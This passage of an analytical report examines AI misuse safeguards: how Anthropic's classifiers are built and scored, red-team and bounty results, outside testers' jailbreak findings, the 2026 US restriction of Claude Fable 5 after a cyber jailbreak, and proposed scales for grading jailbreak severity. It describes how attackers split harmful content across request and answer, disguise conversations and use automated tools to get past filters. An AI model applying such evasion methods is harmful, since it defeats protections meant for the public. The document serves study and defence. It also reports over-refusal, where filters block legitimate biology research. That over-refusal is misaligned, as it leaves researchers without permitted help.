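It also gives up some protection against people who need only a little help. A trained chemist stuck on one step does not need a universal jailbreak, and neither does someone who can get a good plan in an afternoon and carry it out without the model. Anthropic acknowledged that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough, and against routes to CBRN weapons other than those it had focused on. The company thinks these threats are less likely but admits it is uncertain.

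In an early test, Anthropic offered invited outsiders a reward for a universal jailbreak. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed with this goal, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would also show worrying gaps. He is right that "nobody found a universal jailbreak" is a much weaker claim than "nobody got a dangerous answer". Still, it is sensible for a company with limited resources to start with attacks that unlock a whole subject for anyone who copies them.

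Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged that its own safeguards met it. It considered a stricter reading that would have required it to guard against every path to harm, but rejected that reading as disproportionate. Outsiders can't fully check that judgment because Anthropic keeps the details of its threat models internal.

### How the classifiers learn what to block

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary English, and the classifiers are language models trained to apply it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, describe the method, which has five main steps:

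1. **Write the rules.** The developers list types of content to block and types to allow. In Anthropic's own example, a recipe for mustard is fine but a recipe for mustard gas is not. The list of allowed content matters as much as the other one, because it teaches the classifier not to block everything that mentions chemistry.
2. **Generate examples.** A model without refusal training writes requests and answers for every category, both harmful and harmless. Software then translates and rephrases them and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. Another model invents new attacks.
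3. **Train the classifiers.** Two language models learn to predict the correct label for each example. The training also includes a large stock of harmless material, to reduce over-refusal.
4. **Set the thresholds.** Each classifier produces a score, and the developers choose how high it must be before the classifier blocks something. A lower threshold catches more attacks and more innocent users.
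5. **Screen the conversation.** The input classifier checks the user's request. If the request passes, the output classifier checks the model's answer while the model is writing it.

The output classifier has the harder task because it must judge an answer before it is complete, so that the company can show the text as the model writes it. After each token, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer as soon as that estimate crosses the threshold. Towards the end of training, the classifier is scored on its highest estimate so far, which matches real use, where it can't reverse a decision to stop.

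The written rules make the system easy to update. If the developers learn of a new threat, they can add a category, generate new examples and retrain. Real requests from people trying to build weapons are rare, and the developers don't have to collect them.

### What the first version stopped

Anthropic tested the classifiers with 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts on chemical weapons. Claude gave harmful answers to 86% of them when it relied on refusal training alone, and to 4.4% when the classifiers were added.

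The researchers kept only attempts that worked on a model with no safety training, so the 86% measures how often fairly good attacks succeeded, not how often people who asked Claude about weapons got an answer. That selection also makes the fall to 4.4% impressive. But the attacks were fixed, so the test does not measure how well the system resists a person who adapts.

Human red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, was a better test of that. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten forbidden questions. Of these, 183 actively took part and spent more than 3,000 hours on it, by Anthropic's estimate. None of their 113 reports showed the prototype answering all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives.

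One report initially seemed to have succeeded because a software error had let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier flagged the answer. The classifier had worked, but a user would still have received the text.

The red-teamers did get some harmful information. Nine reports answered more than six of the questions at the half-detail standard, and Anthropic paid out $95,000. Sharma and colleagues point out that some of the best reports exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that earned points for their breadth. More than 30 reports answered the easiest question, but only four answered the hardest.

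The prototype would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The improved version, which reached the 4.4% figure, raised refusals of ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the computation needed for each answer, but its rules covered only chemical weapons. When the researchers applied the improved method to the full CBRN rules, it refused about 1.74% of traffic, more than four times as much.

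Anthropic then put a version online for a week in February 2025 and let anyone attack it. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which has the same title as the paper, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood the attacks for five days. In the last two days, four participants got it to answer all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It paid the four a total of $55,000.

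This public test was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal use it could fix a weakness as soon as it saw someone exploiting it. The test was harder in that participants had only a week, while a real attacker would have longer.

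### The second generation

The first classifiers read the request and the answer separately. Attackers found ways to make each look harmless alone, even when the two were obviously harmful together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer in light of the request (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026).

The exchange classifier was more robust than the original pair but took 50% more compute to run. The researchers reduced the compute needed by running a test called a linear probe first. The probe takes the numbers that Claude computes internally while it writes, multiplies each by a learned weight, and adds up the results. Claude has to compute these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no compute.

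When the probe's score is high, the system sends the exchange to the larger classifier and combines the two scores, weighting the probe's by 0.55 and the classifier's by 0.45. About 5.5% of traffic goes through this second check. A false alarm from the probe alone therefore uses some extra computing but does not block anybody.

The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, which is what defence in depth requires. Two external classifiers agreed with each other more than the probe agreed with either kind of external judgment the researchers compared it with. Combining the probe with a classifier also worked better than combining two classifiers.

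The table gives the results for each stage. A "high-risk flaw" is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions.

| System | Attempts by red-teamers | High-risk flaws found | Flaws per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost, first version = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, as rebuilt for comparison | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
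| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system, with the probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Red-teamers spent about 1,700 hours on the final system in Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* without finding a universal jailbreak. The paper reports that the system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run the model and lowers the refusal rate by 87% from the 0.38% in the original paper. Compared with the first version as rebuilt for the comparison, refusals fell by only about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%.

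The final system certainly costs less, but the evidence that it is harder to break is weaker. Red-teamers found one high-risk flaw in 198,000 attempts. If the system were no more robust than the first version, they would have found about 3.7 on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time, assuming that flaws turn up independently. One flaw is also too few to show that the final system is more robust than the two intermediate ones.

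Attackers may still succeed even when a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the system with two external classifiers, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

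### Ten thousand false alarms

Whether a refusal rate of 0.05% is negligible depends on how rare malicious requests are. Suppose a company receives 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest stops 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones.

That is about 105 innocent requests for every malicious one. The ratio is the same as for the ordinary misuse filter that wrongly blocked 1% of harmless requests, because malicious requests are ten times rarer in this example. The next table keeps the 10 million requests and the 95% catch rate but uses the refusal rates that Anthropic has reported. It counts all refusals of ordinary traffic as false alarms, which is nearly true when malicious requests are this rare.

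| Share of innocent requests blocked | Innocent requests blocked | Innocent requests blocked for each malicious one |
|---|---|---|
| 44% (early prototype) | 4.4 million | About 46,000 |
| 0.38% (improved first version) | 38,000 | 400 |
| 0.1% (the example above) | 10,000 | 105 |
| 0.05% (second generation) | 5,000 | 53 |

Even 400 false alarms might be acceptable if the filter stopped one person who could otherwise have made a weapon, since most false alarms only annoy somebody for a minute. But the filter cannot identify which of the 95 malicious requests came from people able to use the answer, and possibly none of them did.

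The false alarms also fall unevenly on users. If 1% of the 10 million requests are about chemistry or biology, and all 10,000 false alarms are among them, the filter blocks one in ten of those requests, and a toxicologist might find the chatbot useless. In one of Anthropic's tests, classifiers wrongly blocked 17.9% of a set of expert-level biology questions, and 21.5% after the company retrained them to resist new attacks.

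The latest models have made this problem worse. Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5, which it released in 2026, could significantly help someone trying to build a biological weapon. It therefore launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked and had Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, answer them instead.

Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, August 2026) reported that this cut diverted biology requests by about 85% in testing. People can now ask Fable 5 about their lab results. The classifier still diverts requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic concedes that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

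Better engineering reduced false alarms from 0.38% to 0.05% of traffic, but Anthropic then blocked far more biology than before because it had a more dangerous model. This hurt researchers most, although they have the most to gain from a model that is good at biology. Anthropic plans to give them access after checking who they are, but these checks have the same drawbacks as they do for security professionals.

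### What the British testers found

Companies have an interest in reporting that their safeguards work, so outside tests matter. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, attacks leading models by arrangement with their developers and tells them what it finds. In biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic, it found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks.

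In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of this work. The institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. The forbidden information these jailbreaks extracted was about as accurate as the answers of a similar model with no safeguards.

But they had become much harder to find for some systems. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the first model in ten minutes with an attack that was already public. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

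The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* called this a 40-fold improvement between model generations. That is a slight overstatement, because the comparison covers only two systems in a field where protection varies enormously, and it can't show how much the typical model improved.

Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that breaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. Among recent models from different companies, the time for the same kind of request ranged from about 30 minutes to about five hours.

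Davies attributes the progress mainly to effort and money. In a public competition, the institute found that a model's score on hard science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack. The models that resisted attack longest had extra defences, most of which their developers had built for biology. Biology is also relatively easy to defend in one respect, because the most dangerous requests have few innocent uses, whereas requests to review computer code have many.

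Protection may be spreading beyond biology. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. This is far longer than the ten minutes in 2025, but the models and requests differed, so it is only weak evidence of a trend.

### Hours and dollars as measures

An "expert hour" is an hour that a skilled attacker spends looking for a jailbreak. Expert hours are a natural measure for a safeguard that will eventually fail, just as makers rate safes by how long they resist a burglar with good tools. They are also a better measure of how well a safeguard resists determined users than an average refusal rate is.

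Davies himself calls it a "pretty rough metric". The result depends on who is attacking. In Anthropic's public test of February 2025, the four successful entrants each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average, whereas the institute broke a leading model in just over seven hours. The models, questions and attackers all differed, so the gap doesn't show that Anthropic's system was several times stronger.

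Finding a jailbreak is a search, so the time it takes also depends partly on chance. The first expert took seven hours to break one model, but a second might take two or twenty. With only one time for each model, a twofold difference between models could easily be luck, though a 40-fold difference is probably too large to be.

The number of hours needed to break a safeguard also goes out of date. Once someone publishes a jailbreak, others can break the safeguard just by copying it, until the company fixes the fault. Automated tools let one expert do in an hour what used to take a week. And hours don't measure how much harm a jailbreak could do. Anthropic noted in 2026 that developers and governments had no agreed framework for judging that harm.

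An alternative is to measure the cost of breaking a safeguard in money. The research organisation FAR.AI described such a test in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026). It built software that combines known methods into new attacks, ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend using the software to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain.

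The weakest of the four models cost $58 to break across every domain tested. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its software would cost more than $14,000. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four models, which makes cost a fairer basis for comparison than expert hours. But the software uses a limited set of methods, and an inventive person might find a cheaper jailbreak. FAR.AI warns that it tested the strongest models only against these attacks and has not certified them as safe.

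### What a delay of ten hours is worth

One objection to even the best of these results is that the filter would barely delay a group otherwise able to build a biological weapon. A serious attempt would take months. If it took six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours, and an expert could break a well-defended model in about ten hours, the filter would add 1% to the project.

The objection is strong when the attacker is a capable group, but most people who might misuse a chatbot are not experts at breaking one. Of the 339 people who got past the first question in Anthropic's public test, four got past all eight, or about 1%. The participants had chosen to spend their time on jailbreaking, and a grader told them when they were getting closer. For the other 99%, the filter was more than a ten-hour delay, because they never got past all eight questions.

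An attacker usually tries many things that fail before finding a jailbreak, which gives the company a chance to notice the attempts and suspend the account first. Red-teamers working with the company's permission don't risk suspension or need to spread their attempts over many accounts, so the hours they spend probably understate how long a real attacker would need.

Monitoring does catch some people. In September 2026, Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reported on five cases in which researchers used Claude for biology that might help someone develop biological weapons. Anthropic banned accounts and strengthened its safeguards, but it can't know how many similar users it missed.

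A jailbreak may not last, either. Anthropic pays up to $26,000 for a report of one and hires firms to look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets. It says it can often fix a weakness within one to ten days by training the classifiers on variations of the new attack. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, training on the first half of the attacks cut the success rate of the second half from 11% to 0.53%.

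On this basis, Anthropic expects a highly effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. For a project that takes 60 days, that could still mean 6 to 12 days of access. A patient attacker could save up questions and ask them all on those days. Fast repairs help most if attackers need the model's advice continually, as Anthropic assumes.

A jailbreak often makes the model's answers worse. On a benchmark of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74%, but it scored 32% and 49% under two kinds of attack that disguise the conversation. A novice with no grader could not tell which answers were wrong, and in this field a wrong answer can waste months or injure the person who follows it. But the size of the loss varies, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce accuracy less.

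Together, these replies justify the filters as protection against people with little skill or patience. They are much less reassuring about a well-funded group that develops its own jailbreak, keeps it secret and uses it sparingly. Anthropic designed ASL-3 for sophisticated attackers without state backing, and it considers such a private jailbreak unlikely because bounty hunters and others would probably find the same weakness first. That may be true of weaknesses many people are looking for, but a group with an unusual method could keep it secret for a long time.

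Attackers can also choose another model. If one chatbot costs more than $14,000 to break and another costs $58, the stronger filter mostly sends attackers to the cheaper target. The stronger filter still helps if the other model is worse at answering weapons questions. But as long as any sufficiently capable model is easy to break, even the best filter in the industry does more for its maker's reputation than for public safety.

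### Models that anyone can download

Anthropic's classifiers run on servers that Anthropic controls. Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. Users can then leave out the classifiers, and cheap additional training can remove the model's own tendency to refuse. Nobody monitors the conversations, and if someone discovers a jailbreak, the developer can't repair the copies that people already have. Stolen weights would pose the same problems, so ASL-3 also includes more than 100 security controls against theft, such as limits on how fast data can leave the company's systems.

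One possible protection for downloadable models is to keep dangerous material out of their training data, so that there is less to unlock. The UK institute describes early evidence that this can remove some harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but it is unclear how precisely or how well it works in practice.

The institute accounts for this limit when it argues for strong filters. Outside estimates that it cites put downloadable models about four to eight months behind the best closed ones in late 2025. A filter on a leading model therefore cannot keep a dangerous ability out of circulation permanently, but it can delay the point at which the ability becomes cheap and easy to get. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to tighten controls on dangerous materials or improve outbreak detection, for example, though eight months is a short time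 for either.

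## The US restriction of Claude Fable 5 after its release

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models had. Three days later the US Department of Commerce issued an order that led Anthropic to switch the model off for everyone, because researchers had found a way past its cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic said it knew of no resulting harm. The jailbreak exposed some software bugs and led to the withdrawal of a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. By comparison, GAO got plans for physical attacks out of four chatbots, and the main consequence so far is a promised Senate hearing.

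### What Amazon's researchers found

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came out on the same day and share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations that use it to defend software and networks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5's safeguards were therefore all that kept the public from using those abilities.

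Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak. According to Anthropic, their prompts led Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites press reports that an American company then took its concerns to senior officials.

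Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the order to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, late on the afternoon of Friday 12 June. Anthropic would need a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not mention.

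### An export rule applied to a chatbot

Lutnick relied on two legal powers. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets his department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a particular company to get a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that its product will reach military intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia. Reuters, which saw the letter, reported that officials feared such agencies would use the model.

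The order was the first known use of export controls on a particular leading AI model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Mayer Brown identifies two new legal claims in the order, one of which is that a model itself can be a controlled technology. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights.

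The other claim is that letting somebody use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department advised companies that remote use of software is not an export if the user never receives the technology or source code. Fable 5's users send text and get text back. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it did not already have that power, although legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm powers an agency already claims.

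The order was also poorly suited to the problem. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but the order applied equally to civilians from other countries, such as Canada. Jailbreaks also work regardless of the user's nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify nationality, it could have kept Fable 5 open to Americans without repairing the filter, and an American criminal could have used the same technique.

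On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 Act, whether other models had the same capability, and whether anyone had asked Anthropic to fix the problem first. A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had meanwhile sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers.

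### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic replied on the day of the order in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic had reviewed revealed a few minor flaws that were already known. Before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

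By the end of June Anthropic had also run the same tasks on weaker models. It found that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. If that is right, the order did not keep this particular help from Chinese military intelligence, which could have got it from a Chinese model.

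This is a strong defence, but the company's two accounts differ, and the exploit code appears only in the second. In it, Anthropic describes everything the jailbreak produced as "routine defensive cybersecurity work". Security professionals do write exploit code every day, but the rules Anthropic published in July for Fable 5's filter list exploit development as a high-risk activity that the filter should block.

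The comparison with other models also covers only what Amazon's researchers obtained. On 12 June officials could not rule out that a more determined attacker would get further with the same technique. Anthropic says the technique unlocked none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

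Anthropic had decided that Fable 5 was too dangerous to release without safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if those safeguards are easy to get around, the model poses the kind of foreseeable risk that would prompt a government to step in with any other technology. The argument is sound, but there is little evidence that the safeguards were easy to get around. In FAR.AI's July test, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes, Fable 5's safeguards held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. Anthropic had strengthened its filter by then, so the result is only partial evidence about the model that officials restricted in June.

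### How access returned

The department first relaxed the order for Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick removed the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and for the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The approved organisations run and defend critical infrastructure in the United States. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after Anthropic had switched it off.

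By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request, the user is notified and the request goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, even though the jailbreak it targets gave attackers nothing new, according to Anthropic.

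Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release. It said it would notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the fixes, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

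Nobody has said publicly which of these steps persuaded the department. Lutnick wrote only that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) found it unclear how Anthropic dealt with the concern about foreigners. Because the model returned to users everywhere, the department seems to have dropped that concern or decided that the new filter addressed it. Other companies can learn very little from this order about how to avoid a similar one.

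The order also fit poorly with the government's own policy of voluntary cooperation. President Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June under which companies would voluntarily show the government new models 30 days before general release. After the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners at first because the government asked it to (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In August the White House settled the details of voluntary tests of models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A company that declines a voluntary test now knows that the department has used a compulsory power with immediate effect.

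### How bad a jailbreak has to be

Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no company could release another one. That seems right, since by December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks, which are much worse, in every system it had tested. But a government that waited for proof of harm would act only after an attack. Anthropic accepts that the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts". So the threshold for a recall has to be somewhere between one narrow jailbreak and proof of harm.

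Counting jailbreaks would not provide one, because the count depends on how strict the filter is. Anthropic sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a dangerous request has to look very innocent to get through. It calls these extra refusals a safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A jailbreak that gets past only the margin obtains an answer the company would willingly have given to a user it could trust. Anthropic puts Amazon's finding in this group. It considers narrow jailbreaks that unlock one harmful ability more serious, and universal ones the most serious.

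If officials treated every breach alike, the company with the widest margin would have the most breaches to explain, and could reduce them by blocking less. A company can also dispute whether something is a jailbreak. When a researcher claimed to have broken Fable 5, Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak has to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Under that definition, getting the model past its own refusals didn't count, because the separate classifiers were still working. The definition excludes much of what researchers call a jailbreak, and probably the Amazon finding too.

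### Anthropic's draft scale

Software companies rate security flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, so that a company and its customers mean the same thing by "critical". In July Anthropic published a draft of a similar scale for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak on four dimensions.

The first is capability gain, or uplift, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other AI models. A jailbreak gets the top score if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts. The score falls if many of the answers are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones. If there is no gain, scoring stops and the jailbreak counts as informational, however easy it is to use.

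Breadth is the number of different targets or types of attack that the same technique works on. A technique that exposes only one flaw in one program scores zero. Breadth matters because a real attack usually takes several steps, and an attacker whose technique helps with only one must do the rest without it.

Ease of weaponisation is how little work it takes to get from knowing a jailbreak technique to running an attack. A jailbreak that works on the first try scores high, and one that needs many retries by someone skilled at prompting scores low. Hacking skill belongs under capability gain instead, since an experienced hacker may be bad at prompting a language model.

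The last dimension, discoverability, is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. It is highest for jailbreaks that are already public and zero for those that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential.

The sum of the four scores determines the Cyber Jailbreak Severity level, from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. Graders may never lower the level, but they may raise it, for example if a narrow jailbreak revealed a critical unknown flaw in widely used software or if the company could not repair the weakness soon.

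Anthropic illustrates the first dimension with Log4Shell, a widespread software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak with the same output would rate CJS-0 today, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would rate CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests on other models are right. That rating would suit Anthropic, which drafted the scale after an order it had opposed. Rating jailbreaks this way is still defensible, because withdrawing a model doesn't protect anyone from help that is freely available elsewhere. But the scale is of little use to a government worried about what the next jailbreak might unlock.

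### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, released version 1.0 of a similar framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* found it strikingly close to Anthropic's draft. The Forum's framework also covers only cyberattacks. It scores each jailbreak from zero to three on four dimensions. The first two measure how severe the jailbreak is, and the other two measure how likely attackers are to find and use it.

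| Dimension | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No improvement on existing models and tools | About what the model could do with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target and cannot be adapted | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A highly skilled person has to steer it throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
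| Ease of discovery | Takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Two hypothetical jailbreaks show how the scoring works. The first is a phrase on a public forum that makes a model scan one particular program for bugs that free tools already find. It scores zero for gain and zero for scope, but three for deployment and three for discovery. The second is a private method that restores nearly everything the unprotected model could do, from finding unknown flaws to writing malware. A research team found it at great expense, and it works only if an expert steers every step. It scores three for both gain and scope, and zero for deployment and discovery.

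Both add up to six, but a company should not treat them alike. The Forum avoids this by using capability gain to limit how low or high the rest of the rating can go. The public phrase therefore gets a zero, the bottom of the scale, and the private method cannot be rated that low just because it is hard to find. A zero means the company still has to deal with the phrase, but its ordinary policies are enough.

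These ratings can change quickly. If somebody posted the private method online in a form beginners could use, its total would rise from six to twelve with no change to the model. If a rival then released a free model with the same abilities and no safeguards, the capability gain would fall to zero, and the rating with it, although the attacks would be as damaging as before. The rating would still be a fair guide to whether withdrawing one model would help, but it would poorly reflect how much danger the public is in.

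Neither framework sets a level at which a government should withdraw a model. Anthropic says it will start work on repairs immediately for the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are already using against power grids or banks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December, Kumari reported in *Explained*, and advises against relying on its scale before then. Commerce currently has no agreed standard for judging another report like Amazon's.

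### Who hears about a jailbreak and who grades it

A shared scale helps only if jailbreaks reach someone who will grade them honestly. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that researchers often have no reliable way to report jailbreaks. Both have found universal jailbreaks. Gleave also runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments, so his organisation might gain from some of their proposals.

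They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer definite routes for reporting jailbreaks. Both pay for reports of jailbreaks that help with weapons, but researchers must first be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement that can last indefinitely. Anthropic's agreement covers even weaknesses it has since fixed. The agreements also don't make clear whether a researcher may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

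The companies also grade the reports themselves, often against criteria outsiders can't see, and decide alone how soon to fix a problem. In Gleave's experience, they listen but dispute how serious a finding is. They have reasons to play findings down, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside attacks, and a written record that they knew of a danger could help someone sue them later.

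Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong way to handle such problems, because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It points users to the feedback buttons in its products instead. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. They also point out, correctly, that the buttons leave no room to describe a technique. Google would benefit from knowing about a problem even if it took a year to fix.

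Companies have good reason to keep a weapons jailbreak secret until they have fixed it, but this supports delaying publication by some months, not permanent silence. Anthropic's new programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a more open arrangement is possible. The programme pays nothing, but anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure explains why Anthropic adopted this arrangement for cyber jailbreaks but not for weapons jailbreaks.

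They want companies to publish their grading criteria and let researchers appeal to an independent expert. In the longer term, they propose a clearinghouse that would collect and grade reports, alert the government and every affected company at the same time, and publish how long repairs take. Software security has had a body that coordinates disclosure this way since 1988. In June, such a body could have told both sides how serious Amazon's finding was, but the only detailed public assessment came from the company whose model was at fault.

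### What other laws would have required

The main laws written specifically for frontier AI would not have authorized an export order. They mostly require companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report incidents, and a jailbreak that harms nobody generally does not count as an incident.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which Anthropic has signed, describes how to do so. A serious incident is one that leads to a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights. Finding bugs in a test does not meet this definition. The chapter also covers serious cybersecurity breaches. It could be argued that a jailbreak is one, but the category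 is aimed at events such as the theft of a model's weights.

Another duty in the code fits better. Each company must explain to the EU's AI Office why it considers a model's risks acceptable, and must update the explanation if it has good grounds to think the reasons no longer hold. Near misses can be such grounds. A universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would very likely have required an update, whereas Amazon's finding probably would not, if Anthropic's description of it is accurate. Again, the company itself first judges whether it has such grounds. *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample plan that the nonprofit evaluator METR based mainly on the code, likewise has the developer analyse its own risks and decide which to accept.

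The AI Act also lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the AI Office can first open a structured dialogue with the company. This is much closer to the process Anthropic says it wants than the US letter sent on a Friday afternoon. The Commission's enforcement powers began only in August 2026, too late for this case.

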